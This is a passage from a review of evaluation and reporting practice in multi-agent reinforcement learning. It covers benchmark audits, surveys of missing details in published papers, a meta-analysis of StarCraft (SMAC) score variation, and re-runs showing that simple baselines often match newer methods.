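Some of these details could change a reader's conclusion. HC-MARL's two versions score −131.6 and −146.2, and its results table compares them with a score of −181.62 from H-MARL Meta, a variant of H-MARL that learns its top-level rules. H-MARL Expert's published score of −129.53 is better than both HC-MARL scores, although its lead over the higher one is well within the noise.

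HC-MARL's Restore count also seems inconsistent with its score. Its agents restore about 230 machines per episode, which should lose them about 230 points from Restores alone, yet the version with that action table loses only 146.2 points in total. Either the score omits the Restore penalty or the scored runs used far fewer Restores. Rice and colleagues hadn't asked HC-MARL's developers which it was.

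ACDZero reports that 71% of its recovery actions were correct, compared with 61% for KEEP, but doesn't define "correct". Rice and colleagues tried two definitions on KEEP's Restores and found that 45.6% were correct if the intruder had to be on the machine, and 71.6% if an earlier alert about the machine was enough. That difference of 26 percentage points is larger than the 10-point gap between ACDZero and KEEP. ACDZero's score of −150.03 is better evidence for its method, because its 44-point lead over KEEP is probably too large to be sampling noise.

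Missing details make a comparison hard to check, but they don't make it wrong. Rice and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score should disclose five things:

1. The checkpoint's size and digital fingerprint, the version of the code, and whether the checkpoint is the released one or a retrained one.
2. Whether the policy samples its actions, the environment and policy seeds, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures.
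3. What the score counts, by what rule and on which scenario, including what makes an action "correct".
4. Which intruder the defender faced.
5. Whether action counts refer to orders sent or actions carried out, how many Restores there were of each kind, and whether all the agents' actions were subject to the charge.

The first four items adapt general advice on reinforcement learning experiments, including the protocol by Gorsane and colleagues. The fifth is for simulators like this one, where actions take time.

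The audit covers one benchmark and two learned defenders. Rice and colleagues make no claim about simulators that don't share CAGE 4's control code, and the same fault couldn't have occurred in CAGE Challenge 2, where every action took one step. They also didn't build an agent that relies on the standard observation. Switching off a check in a finished policy shows how much the check helps that policy, but an agent trained without one might learn to send fewer useless orders.

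### Silent defects in an electric-vehicle simulation

Also in November 2026, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach reported an audit of their own code in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*. Their benchmark assigns electric vehicles to charging stations in simulated traffic on the road networks of Rabat and Tangier. It compares five methods: random choice, a hand-written rule, and three learning algorithms, including the deep Q-network (DQN) and a variant called Double DQN. The methods take turns at the same task and don't interact, so this isn't strictly a MARL benchmark, but the same defects could easily occur in one. None of the five defects stopped the simulation or produced an obviously wrong result.

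| Defect | What happened | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared random numbers | Station failures and the algorithms' own choices used the same generator | Failure counts differed in all 42 pairs of runs that should have matched |
| Misplaced reward limit | A limit meant for one version of the reward also applied to the version without it | Not measured |
| Distance scaled twice | The penalty for a detour almost vanished at the end of a trip | At most 1/10,000 of its intended size |
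| Repeated counting | The software counted a rejected vehicle again every second | 9,402 rejections for 75 vehicles per episode in one configuration |
| Missing inputs | The documentation listed 17 inputs, but the networks received 13 | A different preferred action in about 16% of situations |

The shared generator undermines the common practice of giving two algorithms the same seed so that both face the same conditions. A generator with a given seed always produces the same list of numbers, but DQN could use up to 64 of them in one learning step, while the random method used one. The two soon reached different places in the list, so stations failed at different times. CAGE 4's script has a different problem, which is that it does not seed the policy's choices. Separate generators for the policy and the environment, each with a recorded seed, would solve both problems.

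Moumni and colleagues checked whether the shared generator had affected an earlier comparison of two reward designs. They did 56 new training runs, half with the shared generator and half with separate ones. The sequence of station failures differed in all 28 pairs, but the comparison of the reward designs didn't change detectably. With only seven seeds per condition, they could have missed a modest effect.

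The repeated counting caused the most visible damage. It inflated the number of rejections 125-fold in the worst configuration Moumni and colleagues describe, about 100-fold on average in Rabat and about 10-fold in Tangier. It also filled the algorithms' training data with near-copies of the same failure, though they didn't measure how this affected learning.

The missing inputs would matter to anyone reusing a checkpoint, because a network built from the documentation would have 17 inputs and the saved weights are for 13. Moumni and colleagues compared networks of both sizes on 499 recorded situations. The selected actions differed in 16.6% of cases for DQN and 16.3% for Double DQN, but waiting times, completed charges, energy delivered and vehicles served showed no statistically significant difference.

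The study therefore gives good evidence that serious coding errors can go unnoticed when results look plausible, but little that these errors changed which method performed best. It covers only one project, so it can't show how common such errors are.

Moumni and colleagues turned their findings into eight checks, each of which takes less than a day. One is to keep a rejected vehicle in the simulation for several steps and confirm that the counter rises only once. When they later rebuilt the benchmark, the checks exposed two new defects. In one, vehicles that had finished charging never left, so the stations stayed full for 585 consecutive episodes. They found three other defects only through wider inspection, including one that made the software simulate all three traffic periods when the settings specified only one.

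## Surveys of how published papers evaluate and report

Surveys look only at what papers report, but they cover many papers, while an audit that traces a misleading score to a particular rule in a simulator usually covers one benchmark. In the first survey of this kind in MARL, Gorsane and colleagues recorded how 75 papers on cooperative tasks from 2016 to 2022 had tested their algorithms. About a third of the papers didn't report any measure of how much their scores varied, and scores for the same algorithm on the same StarCraft map differed widely between papers.

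### Missing details in 75 papers

Gorsane and colleagues searched a preprint server for terms such as "Multi-agent RL" and added papers from reference lists, finishing in April 2022. They kept peer-reviewed papers in English that dealt only with cooperative tasks. For each paper, they recorded the algorithms, environments, maps, software versions, training length, number of runs and results. If a paper showed its results only in a graph, they read off the final value to within 5%.

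| Detail | Papers without it, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Length of training | 10 |
| How the paper combined scores from several runs | 21 |
| Number of independent training runs | 22 |
| Any measure of spread | 26 |
| Public code repository | 39 |
| Ablation study | 42 |
| Number of test episodes at each evaluation | 49 |
| How often evaluation took place during training | 55 |
| Statistical test | 74 |

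Some of the 26 papers without a measure of spread used only one training run, so they had no spread to report. Papers that do report spread mostly give a standard deviation, a 95% confidence interval or an interquartile range, and the published version of the survey by Gorsane and colleagues finds no sign of a standard choice. The lack of statistical tests also matters. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) ran a simple t-test on the published tables of four offline papers and found that many of the best scores were not significantly better than the next best.

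An ablation study removes the components of a new method one at a time to see which ones produce the gain. Without an ablation, a reader can't tell whether the new idea helped or the team used a better optimiser. Ablations were rare in the early years and became more common, but roughly 40% of the papers from 2021 still had none.

Researchers typically did 10 to 20 training runs in an older version of the StarCraft battles, but settled on about five after SMAC appeared in 2019. Gorsane and colleagues suggest that the number may have fallen because SMAC requires more computation. Agarwal and colleagues found that good bootstrap intervals need ten runs.

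The table probably overstates how much information is lost. The annotators worked from the papers, and 36 of the 75 have a public repository that may contain settings the text omits, as EPyMARL's does for its frozen prey. The second-to-last row also applies only to papers that paused training at regular intervals to test their agents, since a paper that tested them only once, at the end, had no interval to report. Omitting the spread and the number of runs is harder to excuse, because a reader needs both to judge whether a gain of a few points is meaningful.

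### QMIX on one StarCraft map

QMIX was the most common algorithm in the survey, appearing in 35 papers, so it gives the best check on whether papers agree. Twelve of the 35 report its win rate in the MMM2 battle, and Gorsane and colleagues plot these results on a graph that runs from about 40% to about 90%.

Differences in setup explain part of this range. The papers used at least two versions of StarCraft II, and some don't identify theirs. Training lasted from 2 million to 60 million steps. But the scores still differed when Gorsane and colleagues compared papers that matched on the version, the training length and any other details the papers mentioned. They found similar disagreement on three other maps among papers that all used 2 million training steps.

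Gorsane and colleagues conclude that unreported details of the code or the evaluation account for some of the variation. This is likely, since earlier work had shown that changing the optimiser, the exploration schedule or the number of simulators running in parallel can shift a MARL score considerably. But their comparison can't separate the effect of such details from chance. Dividing twelve papers among three version labels and five training lengths leaves very few papers in each matched group, and two teams that did everything identically would still get different averages from five runs each.

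The survey also can't establish which score is right. A low score could come from a poorly tuned QMIX, and a high one could come from extra tricks that aren't part of the published algorithm. Because the scores disagree, it is risky to compare a baseline score from one paper with a new method's score from another. Rerunning QMIX avoids this problem, but a weak run makes the new method look better than it is, as with the retrained KEEP policies.

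### From fourteen maps to six

SMAC offered many maps, and researchers could choose which ones to use. Gorsane and colleagues counted 39 different SMAC maps across the 75 papers they surveyed. Half of the maps appeared in only one or two papers, and most papers used just a handful of maps. Researchers could therefore run many maps and publish only the results that suited their method.

To find out how much this could matter, Gorsane and colleagues went back to the experiment that introduced SMAC. Samvelyan and colleagues had released their raw data, which cover five training runs of four algorithms (QMIX, VDN, COMA and the independent learner IQL) on 14 maps. They had concluded that QMIX performs best and learns fastest.

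The re-analysis used three of the tools that Agarwal and colleagues recommended. The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of algorithm X beats a random run of algorithm Y on the same map, averaged over the maps. Five runs of each algorithm give 25 pairs per map, and a tie counts as half a win. A value of 0.5 means no difference. A performance profile plots the fraction of runs that exceed each possible score, and a sample efficiency curve plots the average score against the number of training steps.

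On all 14 maps, the tools confirmed that QMIX was best. Gorsane and colleagues then kept six maps, which they describe as two easy, two medium and two hard. The selection looks fair, and both its size and its mix of difficulties were common in the literature. On these six maps, with the same agents and training, QMIX no longer performed better than VDN, and VDN learned faster.

The original win rates for five of the 14 maps, as listed in *Quantifying Statistical Heterogeneity and Reproducibility in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), suggest how this happened:

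| Map | QMIX | VDN | Among the six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 43.4% | 0.9% | No |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 45.5% | 15.9% | No |
| 1c3s5z | 71.9% | 64.6% | No |
| 5m_vs_6m | 49.4% | 50.7% | Yes |
| 3s_vs_5z | 63.4% | 66.4% | Yes |

QMIX led on the three maps that the selection dropped, with a very large margin on MMM2, while VDN was slightly ahead on the two maps that the selection kept. Much of QMIX's overall advantage apparently came from a few maps, so the two algorithms looked equal without them.

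There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14, although far fewer include two maps of each difficulty. Gorsane and colleagues present one of them. Their example shows that a reasonable-looking selection can reverse a conclusion. It doesn't show that this happens often or that any particular team chose its maps dishonestly, since a team might pick the same six because it lacks the resources to run all 14.

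By 2021, the best published win rate was at or near 100% on most of 14 popular SMAC maps and between 80% and 90% on the few others, so a new method had little room left to show an improvement on them. Gorsane and colleagues ask whether the field had overfitted to SMAC, meaning that researchers had tuned their methods to these maps at the expense of other uses. The graph of best scores isn't enough to answer this, because some of the rise would have happened without better algorithms. The number of papers was growing, and the best of many noisy results tends to be higher than the best of a few.

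### Papers from April to December 2022

Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from the rest of 2022 to the same database. (This is not the Singh behind H-MARL.) Four of these researchers had worked on the first survey, and the team selected papers by the same standards, so the two sets of counts should be reasonably comparable.

| | First survey | April to December 2022 |
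|---|---|---|
| No measure of spread | 26 of 75 papers | 31% |
| No method given for combining runs | 21 of 75 papers | 20% |
| Used COMA | 22 of 75 papers | None |
| Used MADDPG | 25 of 75 papers | About a quarter |
| Used MAPPO | 10 of 75 papers | About one in six |

The last two figures are approximate because the published percentages don't match any whole number of papers in the sample of 29. Singh and colleagues give 25.8% for MADDPG and 16.1% for MAPPO, which correspond to eight and five papers out of 31. The 31% for papers that give no measure of spread does fit the sample (nine of 29), but the text describes it confusingly. It seems to say that the share of papers *with* a measure of spread went from 33.8% to 31%, whereas 33.8% is the first survey's figure for papers *without* one.

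The clearest change is that papers stopped using COMA, which performs poorly on current benchmarks. If papers had kept using it at the old rate, the chance of 29 papers all omitting it would be less than one in 10,000. Papers also used fewer of SMAC's easy maps. Singh and colleagues welcome this because almost any recent algorithm can win on those maps. The share of papers that don't explain how they combined their runs fell, but in a sample this small the drop could easily be chance.

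SMAC was still the most popular environment by a large margin, followed by MPE. Nearly a third of papers still gave no measure of spread. QMIX's scores continued to vary widely between papers, and the variation clearly narrowed only on easy maps such as 8m, a battle between two groups of eight marines. This is expected, because most versions of an algorithm win nearly every battle on such maps.

Singh and colleagues call it alarming that "metric reporting", as they term it in the text, fell from 75% of papers in 2021 to 63% in 2022. The caption of the matching graph refers instead to the reporting of evaluation runs, so it isn't certain which of the two declined. With only a few dozen papers in each year, a drop of 12 percentage points could also be due to chance.

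The follow-up came too early to test whether the first survey improved practice, although its title suggests such a test. Gorsane and colleagues published their findings, together with a proposed evaluation protocol, in September 2022. Conference papers usually go through months of review, so most of the 29 teams must have finished their experiments before they could have read those findings. The follow-up is better seen as a second measurement of practice before the first survey could affect it. No later survey seems to have repeated the counts of missing details, so those counts describe practice only up to 2022.

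### How much of the spread is chance

*Quantifying Statistical Heterogeneity and Reproducibility in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boston University, October 2025) applies the methods of medical meta-analysis to the spread in SMAC scores. The researchers screened 324 studies and kept the 22 that reported unmodified SMAC battles, showed full learning curves with a measure of spread, and included at least four of five older algorithms (IQL, VDN, QMIX, COMA and QTRAN). They then read the win rates at 2 million steps from the published graphs for five popular maps, which gave 25 combinations of algorithm and map.

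For each combination, they estimated how much of the variation came from real differences between studies:

I² = 100% × τ² / (τ² + v̄)

τ² is the variance between studies, and v̄ is the average variance within a study, which reflects random variation between training runs. An I² of 0% means that this random variation could explain all the disagreement between studies, while an I² of 80% means that four-fifths of the variance comes from differences between the studies. I² was at least 80% in 17 of the 25 combinations. Differences between laboratories therefore usually outweighed random variation in training, even though the results being compared were for the same algorithm, map and number of steps.

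I² is a ratio, so it can be high even when the differences between studies are trivial. On MMM2, IQL wins about 0.8% of its battles on average, but its I² is 92.6%. Nearly every study reports no wins, so the few wins that are reported account for most of the tiny variance. At least three of the 17 high I² values arise this way.

On the other hand, the appendix sets the within-study variance equal to the squared standard deviation of single runs. Each study reports an average, so this number would usually be divided by the number of runs. Without that division, v̄ is about five times too large for a study with five runs, and I² is too low. If τ² stayed the same, the correction would raise an I² of 80% to about 95%. The overall finding that laboratories differ by more than chance therefore looks sound, though 17 shouldn't be taken as an exact count.

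The researchers also calculated 95% prediction intervals, the range in which the true average of a new study would probably fall. On the supposedly easy map 1c3s5z, QMIX's average win rate across all the studies is 88.1%, but its interval extends down to around 50% or lower. Some intervals on harder maps extend below 0% or above 100%, which is impossible. The model assumes a normal distribution, which fits badly near the ends of the scale, so the intervals are best read as a sign of wide disagreement rather than as precise limits.

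The pooled averages differ from the scores in the paper that introduced SMAC. QMIX's pooled win rate on MMM2 is 55.7%, compared with the original 43.4%. A new method that won half its battles there would beat QMIX by about 7 points using the original score but lose by about 6 using the pooled average. On 2c_vs_64zg, the pooled win rate is lower, at 11.2% compared with the original 45.5%. The pooled figure has a standard error of 26 points, so the original score is well within its margin of error, although the meta-analysis treats the difference as an important reversal.

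The researchers also tested three possible causes of the differences in win rates between studies: the StarCraft version, the year of publication and the completeness of each paper's reporting. They scored completeness from 0 to 4, with one point each for listing the main settings, giving the number of test episodes, naming the StarCraft version and sharing code. Only the year of publication helped to explain the win rates. It accounted for 17% of the variance between studies, perhaps because default settings and tools changed over time. The evidence for this link is modest, with a p-value of 0.024 after three tests.

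The test checked whether more complete papers report higher or lower win rates on average. It did not check whether their scores agree more closely with one another, which is what better reporting should achieve. If complete papers all reported about 60% and incomplete ones anything between 30% and 90%, the averages could be the same and the test would show no difference. The result therefore does not establish that better reporting has no effect, and it is still unknown how much the omissions counted by Gorsane and colleagues contribute to the spread in scores.

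The choice of studies also limits the result. Papers had to report a measure of spread to qualify, which would exclude about a third of those in the first survey. Disagreement may well be greater among less careful papers. Two of the 22 studies also appear to be versions of the same paper, about an algorithm called RMIX. If they share results, the literature would look slightly more consistent than it is.

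Neither MARL survey tried to reproduce the results it covered. Their figures are counts of omissions or measures of spread, so they can't be used to estimate the share of MARL results that are wrong. The meta-analysis cites a 2019 study that did attempt reproductions, in which Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with about 63%.

### No column for co-players

Neither survey recorded how researchers had made the opponents or partners in their experiments. The public *MARL dataset* behind the first survey has columns for the environment, map, settings, version, algorithm, software libraries, measure of spread and number of seeds, among others, but none for co-players. An annotator might have put something about them under "environment settings", but Gorsane and colleagues didn't ask for this in their published annotation rules. Singh and colleagues extended the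 same database and don't report a count of how co-players were made either.

The paper uses "evaluation frequency" for how often testing takes place and "evaluation duration" for the number of test episodes, but the dataset's description defines them the other way round. Anyone who reuses the dataset should check both columns.

The missing information matters little for SMAC, because the enemy follows a script that comes with the map. It matters more for MPE, which 33 of the 75 papers used. Predator-prey was the most popular MPE task, and the database stores its results under that name whether the prey was a frozen network, a hand-written rule or still learning. Using the database to study the spread of MADDPG's predator-prey scores, as Gorsane and colleagues did for QMIX on SMAC, would mix differences between implementations with differences between prey.

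The restriction to cooperative papers also excludes many benchmarks where pre-trained opponents are most common. Gorsane and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention Melting Pot as one effort to improve evaluation in competitive and mixed games. As a result, the surveys can't show how many MARL papers use pre-trained policies, how many describe how those policies were trained, or how many release the checkpoints.

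A smaller review does classify partners, though it doesn't count papers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, looked at tests of zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to work with unfamiliar partners without further training. Most of this work uses Overcooked. They found six kinds of partner:

- human players
- networks trained to imitate humans
- agents trained by playing with copies of themselves
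- agents trained to adapt to others
- hand-written specialists
- agents that act at random

They rate all of these except human players as reproducible. That seems generous for the trained partners, since the same training procedure can produce different ones.

Wang and colleagues also describe two problems that readers can detect only if a paper explains where its partners came from. If a team makes its test partners by the same method as its training partners, the two groups may behave alike, which makes the test a poor measure of how agents perform with unfamiliar partners. Other studies test competing methods with each other's trained agents. One method may have trained with similar agents while another has not, which gives it an unfair advantage. A survey could look for both problems by recording how each study produced its training partners and its test partners.

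## Re-runs against strong baselines

A survey can show that QMIX's scores differ widely between papers, but finding out whether a newer algorithm would beat a well-configured QMIX takes new training runs on the same tasks. Several teams have done such runs since 2021. In most of their comparisons, simple algorithms matched or beat newer methods presented as more advanced, though the newer methods won on some tasks.

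### Three studies from 2021

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* compared nine algorithms and introduced EPyMARL. Papoudakis and colleagues chose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) separately for each algorithm in each environment. They tried a grid of combinations on one task, with three seeds per combination, and used the best combination for all of that environment's tasks. They then ran the final experiments with five seeds and used t-tests to compare the best algorithm on each task with the others.

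No algorithm did best on every task, so the choice of tasks could determine which one looked best. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO reached a return of 49.42 and QMIX only 0.30, yet QMIX did best in predator-prey. Independent Q-learning, one of the simplest methods in the study, had the highest return of the nine algorithms on the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z.

QMIX's monotonic mixing constraint prevents it from representing some team rewards correctly, so later algorithms relaxed the constraint and reported better results on SMAC. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, read the code of these variants and found that their scores depended heavily on details unrelated to the constraint. They then changed similar details in QMIX. With eight simulators running in parallel,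 a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) raised the win rate on the corridor map by 100 percentage points. Reducing random exploration gradually over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z, but extending this to a million steps made learning collapse.

Hu and colleagues also gave QMIX and its variants the same kind of hyperparameter search. QMIX averaged a 94.9% win rate on the harder tasks, while VDN and three newer variants averaged between 90.5% and 92.7%. Nearly all of QMIX's lead over the closest variant, Qatten, came from one map, where QMIX won 75% of its battles and Qatten 62%. With five runs each, these results are decent evidence that the variants are no better than QMIX on SMAC, but weak evidence that they are worse.

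Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested PPO, an older algorithm that MARL researchers had neglected because they thought it needed too much data. They compared its multi-agent version, MAPPO, with other methods on particle games, SMAC, Google Research Football and the card game Hanabi. They re-implemented QMIX and MADDPG and gave each a grid search as large as MAPPO's. MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on most of 23 SMAC maps. In a Football drill with three attackers, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts, QMIX in 8%, and CDS, a newer method that rewards agents for behaving differently from each other, in 77%. They copied the SMAC results for RODE, another newer method, from its own paper, and MAPPO was comparable or better on 10 of the 14 maps with the same amount of training.

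Both studies tuned QMIX, but they disagree about how good it is:

| SMAC map | QMIX before tuning, Hu and colleagues | QMIX tuned for each map, Hu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 84.4% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 93% | 9.4% | 88.3% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 93% | 82.8% | 84.4% |

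MAPPO's largest leads over QMIX, on 6h_vs_8z and 27m_vs_30m, disappear when MAPPO is compared instead with the QMIX that Hu and colleagues tuned. The two papers summarize their runs differently, so small gaps in the table mean little, but a gap of more than 80 points does matter. Grid searches of equal size take equal effort, but a search can find a good QMIX configuration only if its grid includes one.

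Recent papers still differ in which version they use. *MA-JEPA* (2026) and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) take QMIX from PyMARL2, the code that Hu and colleagues released. *MALinZero* (2025) and *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) take it from the original PyMARL. Going by the table, an algorithm that won half its battles on corridor could look much better than one version of QMIX and much worse than the other.

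### One baseline name for several algorithms

The most detailed re-run concerns offline MARL, where algorithms learn from recordings of earlier policies. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* examines five papers from leading venues, which introduced the algorithms MAICQ, OMAR, MADT, CFCQL and OMIGA. Between them, the papers used 12 SMAC maps. No map appears in all five papers, and six appear in only one.

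All five papers compare their algorithms with a multi-agent version of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a single-agent method that keeps an agent from overvaluing actions missing from the recordings. They call this baseline MA-CQL, CQL-MA or MACQL, and they build it differently. The OMAR paper starts from MADDPG, the OMIGA paper splits the team's value among the agents, and the CFCQL paper describes its version as a "naive extension". Only the CFCQL paper came with the baseline's full code.

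The OMAR and CFCQL papers both report results for multi-agent CQL (MACQL) on the same recordings of an expert team in Spread, a particle game in which agents must cover a set of landmarks. On a scale where the expert scores 100, MACQL scores 98.2 in one paper and 12.2 in the other. Both papers could truthfully report beating MACQL, but the version that scores 12.2 is much easier to beat.

Formanek's team also ran two algorithms that could reasonably be called MACQL, one built on QMIX and one on MADDPG. The MADDPG version did better on the SMAC map 8m, and the QMIX version did better on 5m_vs_6m. If a paper named its algorithm only as "MACQL", readers couldn't tell which of these results to expect.

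Training length can matter just as much. On 8m, the QMIX version was ahead of behavioural cloning (imitating the recorded actions) after 25,000 training updates but behind after 50,000. A researcher who tests in the simulator throughout training could stop at the point that gives the better result. Offline methods are meant for situations where such testing isn't possible, yet none of the five papers controls for how much tuning its developers did in the simulator.

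### Missing recordings and altered environments

The team wanted to test simple baselines on the original datasets but could not obtain many of them. The five papers used 126 datasets, if those the CFCQL paper reused from the OMAR paper are counted once.

| Datasets | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MADT, SMAC | 62 | The download failed |
| MAICQ, SMAC | 4 | The link was broken |
| OMAR, SMAC | 4 | Not available |
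| OMAR, predator-prey and a related game | 8 | No baseline results |
| OMAR, simulated robot, random policy | 1 | Not available |
| All others | 47 | Tested |

Trained policies had produced most of these recordings. Without the checkpoints, nobody can record the missing ones again exactly.

The eight datasets from predator-prey and the related game show the trouble that frozen co-players can cause. According to the appendix, OMAR's customized environment needed pre-trained policies for the adversaries, and there were few details on how to load them. The team also reports that it couldn't get the recordings, which is hard to reconcile with the main text, where they are listed as accessible, and with the appendix's links to converted copies of both sets. The frozen policies may therefore have been the real obstacle. Either way, a team that specialises in offline MARL had difficulty running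 a published environment because its co-players were poorly documented.

Some environments had also changed without getting a new name. MAMuJoCo, where each agent controls some joints of a simulated robot, normally gives each agent only part of the information about the robot, but the OMIGA paper's version lets every agent observe everything. OMIGA also uses a modified SMAC, apparently the one Yu and colleagues introduced for MAPPO. As a result, OMIGA's recordings of 5m_vs_6m are incompatible with CFCQL's recordings of the same map. OMAR's particle games differ from the maintained versions in PettingZoo. Formanek's team used each paper's own environment to keep the comparison fair to that paper, but advises others to use standard versions.

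### Simple baselines on 47 datasets

The team trained its own baselines on each paper's original recordings and copied the competing methods' scores from their papers. Running each paper's original code on those recordings would have been better, but too much of the code was missing or broken.

The baselines were deliberately simple. For SMAC, the main one was independent Q-learning, which shares no information between agents, with the CQL penalty. For the particle games and robots, the team used independent agents that partly imitate the recordings, and for the robots also MADDPG with the CQL penalty. Each result is the average of ten training runs, tested for 32 episodes at the end of training. The team used a t-test to compare the baseline with the best published result on that dataset.

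The baselines matched or beat the best published result on 35 of the 47 datasets. "Matched" means that the t-test found no significant difference. The tables in the appendix allow a finer count:

| Environment | Baseline significantly better | No significant difference | Baseline significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle games | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Simulated robots | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| SMAC | 8 | 11 | 9 |
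| Total | 19 | 16 | 12 |

The simple methods clearly won on 19 datasets and clearly lost on 12. The baseline had a lower average in seven of the 16 draws, and since most published results come from only five runs, there could be a real difference even where the result was a draw. The case against the newer algorithms is strong on the robot datasets and much weaker on SMAC, where the baseline lost slightly more often than it won.

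The baselines won some comparisons by a wide margin. On recordings of random play in Spread, the imitating agents scored 130.33, while the best published score was 62.2. But no single baseline did well on every dataset. On expert recordings of a robot cheetah with six agents, the imitating agents had a return of 4,764, while MADDPG with the CQL penalty had −107. For the robots, the headline result uses the better of the two baselines on each dataset. This favours the baselines somewhat, although the published score they are compared with is also the best of several methods.

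The team kept hyperparameters mostly fixed to avoid an unfair advantage from tuning. One setting of MADDPG with CQL was an exception, because its best value differed between the ant, hopper and cheetah robots.

### The risk in copied scores

Copying the scores of rival methods prevents the objection that the team ran those methods badly. But the copied scores may come from different software, a different way of choosing the final policy or a different scale.

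The last of these may have happened with two cheetah datasets. On one of them, recorded while a policy was still learning, the best published score is 59.5 and the simple baseline's is 719. According to the appendix, the CFCQL paper divides each return by the average return in the dataset. But the published scores generally fall from the expert recordings to the random ones, as they would if all of them were scaled by the same expert score. The baseline's scores rise from 120 on the expert recordings to 157 and then 719 on the weaker ones, as they would if each dataset were scaled separately. If the scales differ, these two comparisons aren't valid. Without them, the count would be 33 of 45, so the overall finding would hardly change.

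A study that re-ran the rivals could settle such questions. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) did this for single-agent offline learning, with five seeds and the same protocol for every method. Its starting point is implicit Q-learning, which unfortunately shares the abbreviation IQL with independent Q-learning. The scores are totals over a set of simulated robot tasks:

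| Method | Published total | Re-run total |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 692.6 | 693.1 |
| IDQL | 739.2 | 738.7 |
| ACTIVE | 747.5 | 734.7 |
| UNIQ | 766.5 | 699.7 |
| PIQL | 738.9 | 544.1 |

ACTIVE, UNIQ and PIQL all modify how implicit Q-learning estimates values. In published results, each scored at least 46 points higher than the original method. In the re-run, UNIQ's lead shrank from 74 points to 7, and PIQL fell 149 points behind. The paper suggests that these variants are more sensitive to hyperparameters and code details. If offline MARL methods behave similarly, copied scores would overstate their performance, and the simple baselines would have done even better in a full re-run. This is only a guess, because nobody has done such a re-run for the five MARL papers.

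### Guidelines for offline comparisons

*Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* also proposes rules for future papers:

- Test on at least two or three environments, with three or four scenarios in each, and disclose any change to the standard version.
- Use existing datasets where possible. Include one recorded mostly from good policies and one from a mixture of good, medium and poor policies. Anyone who makes a new dataset should explain why and publish it.
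- Compare with at least three or four baselines, usually including behavioural cloning, and release the code for any new baseline as well as for the new method.
- Give every algorithm the same number of training updates, and don't use test results to steer training.
- Use ten seeds and 32 test episodes, and report the final average, its standard deviation and a significance test.

The team released its baselines and converted the surviving datasets to one format so that the rules would be easier to follow. Reproducing all of its experiments would take about 20 days on a single laptop-class GPU, which is little compute by the field's standards.

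The rules would have prevented most of the problems the team met, but none of them specifically covers frozen opponents. A paper could follow all of them, publish its recordings and still leave out the policies others need to run the test environment.

### SMAC and Football leaders on fully cooperative tasks

Most leading cooperative algorithms became known for their results against the scripted bots in SMAC and Football. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested 11 algorithms on 21 tasks that have no opponents. The tasks include gathering food that several agents must lift together, delivering shelves in a warehouse, cooking in Overcooked, and opening doors by standing on pressure plates. On each task, they trained every algorithm for the same number of steps, with five seeds.

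Four of the newer algorithms add a way of exploring to an existing method, so the most informative comparison is between each one and the method underneath it. Counting average returns in the published tables gives this result:

| Newer algorithm | Built on | Tasks with a higher average | Same average | Tasks with a lower average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOI | MAA2C | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| EMC | QPLEX | 3 | 3 | 13 |
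| MASER | QMIX | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| CDS | QPLEX | 8 | 4 | 9 |

EMC has no results for two of the Overcooked kitchens. The counts don't account for noise, and many of the ties are tasks on which both methods failed. Even so, in all four cases, adding the exploration component lowered the average more often than it raised it.

Some of the reversals are drastic. EOI, which rewards agents for being recognisably different from one another, scored 1.6 in an Overcooked kitchen where the two cooks have separate work areas. Plain MAA2C, a simple method in which agents share a critic, scored 487.8 there. In Pistonball, where a row of pistons pushes a ball to the left, EMC scored 265 and the method it builds on scored 991. In a small food-gathering task with a maximum score of 1, MASER scored 0 and QMIX scored 0.94.

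The newer methods also did well in some tasks. In a small warehouse with four robots, CDS averaged 27.4 and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO, averaged 24.1, compared with 17.1 for MAPPO. CDS was also among the best in Spread. MAT-DEC, which uses a transformer, had the highest average in that warehouse, 27.9, but its interval was plus or minus 19.7. Papadopoulos and colleagues report 75% confidence intervals, and with five runs, the more usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

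The study also reports training times, which benchmark papers often omit. In the warehouse environment, EMC took 19 days on average and MAA2C took nine hours, so a team with a fixed computing budget could run MAA2C about 50 times for every run of EMC.

PyMARLzoo+, the library behind the study, adds 49 PettingZoo tasks, five Overcooked kitchens and five tasks from three smaller benchmarks to EPyMARL, and runs all 11 algorithms in one framework. For games that show agents an image, users can choose a frozen image-recognition network that converts it into a short list of numbers. This network is also a pre-trained component, although it isn't a policy. In Pistonball, MAA2C scored 991 with a frozen network and 847 when it learned to process the images during training, so a paper that uses these tasks should report which option it used.

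### How much hyperparameters change

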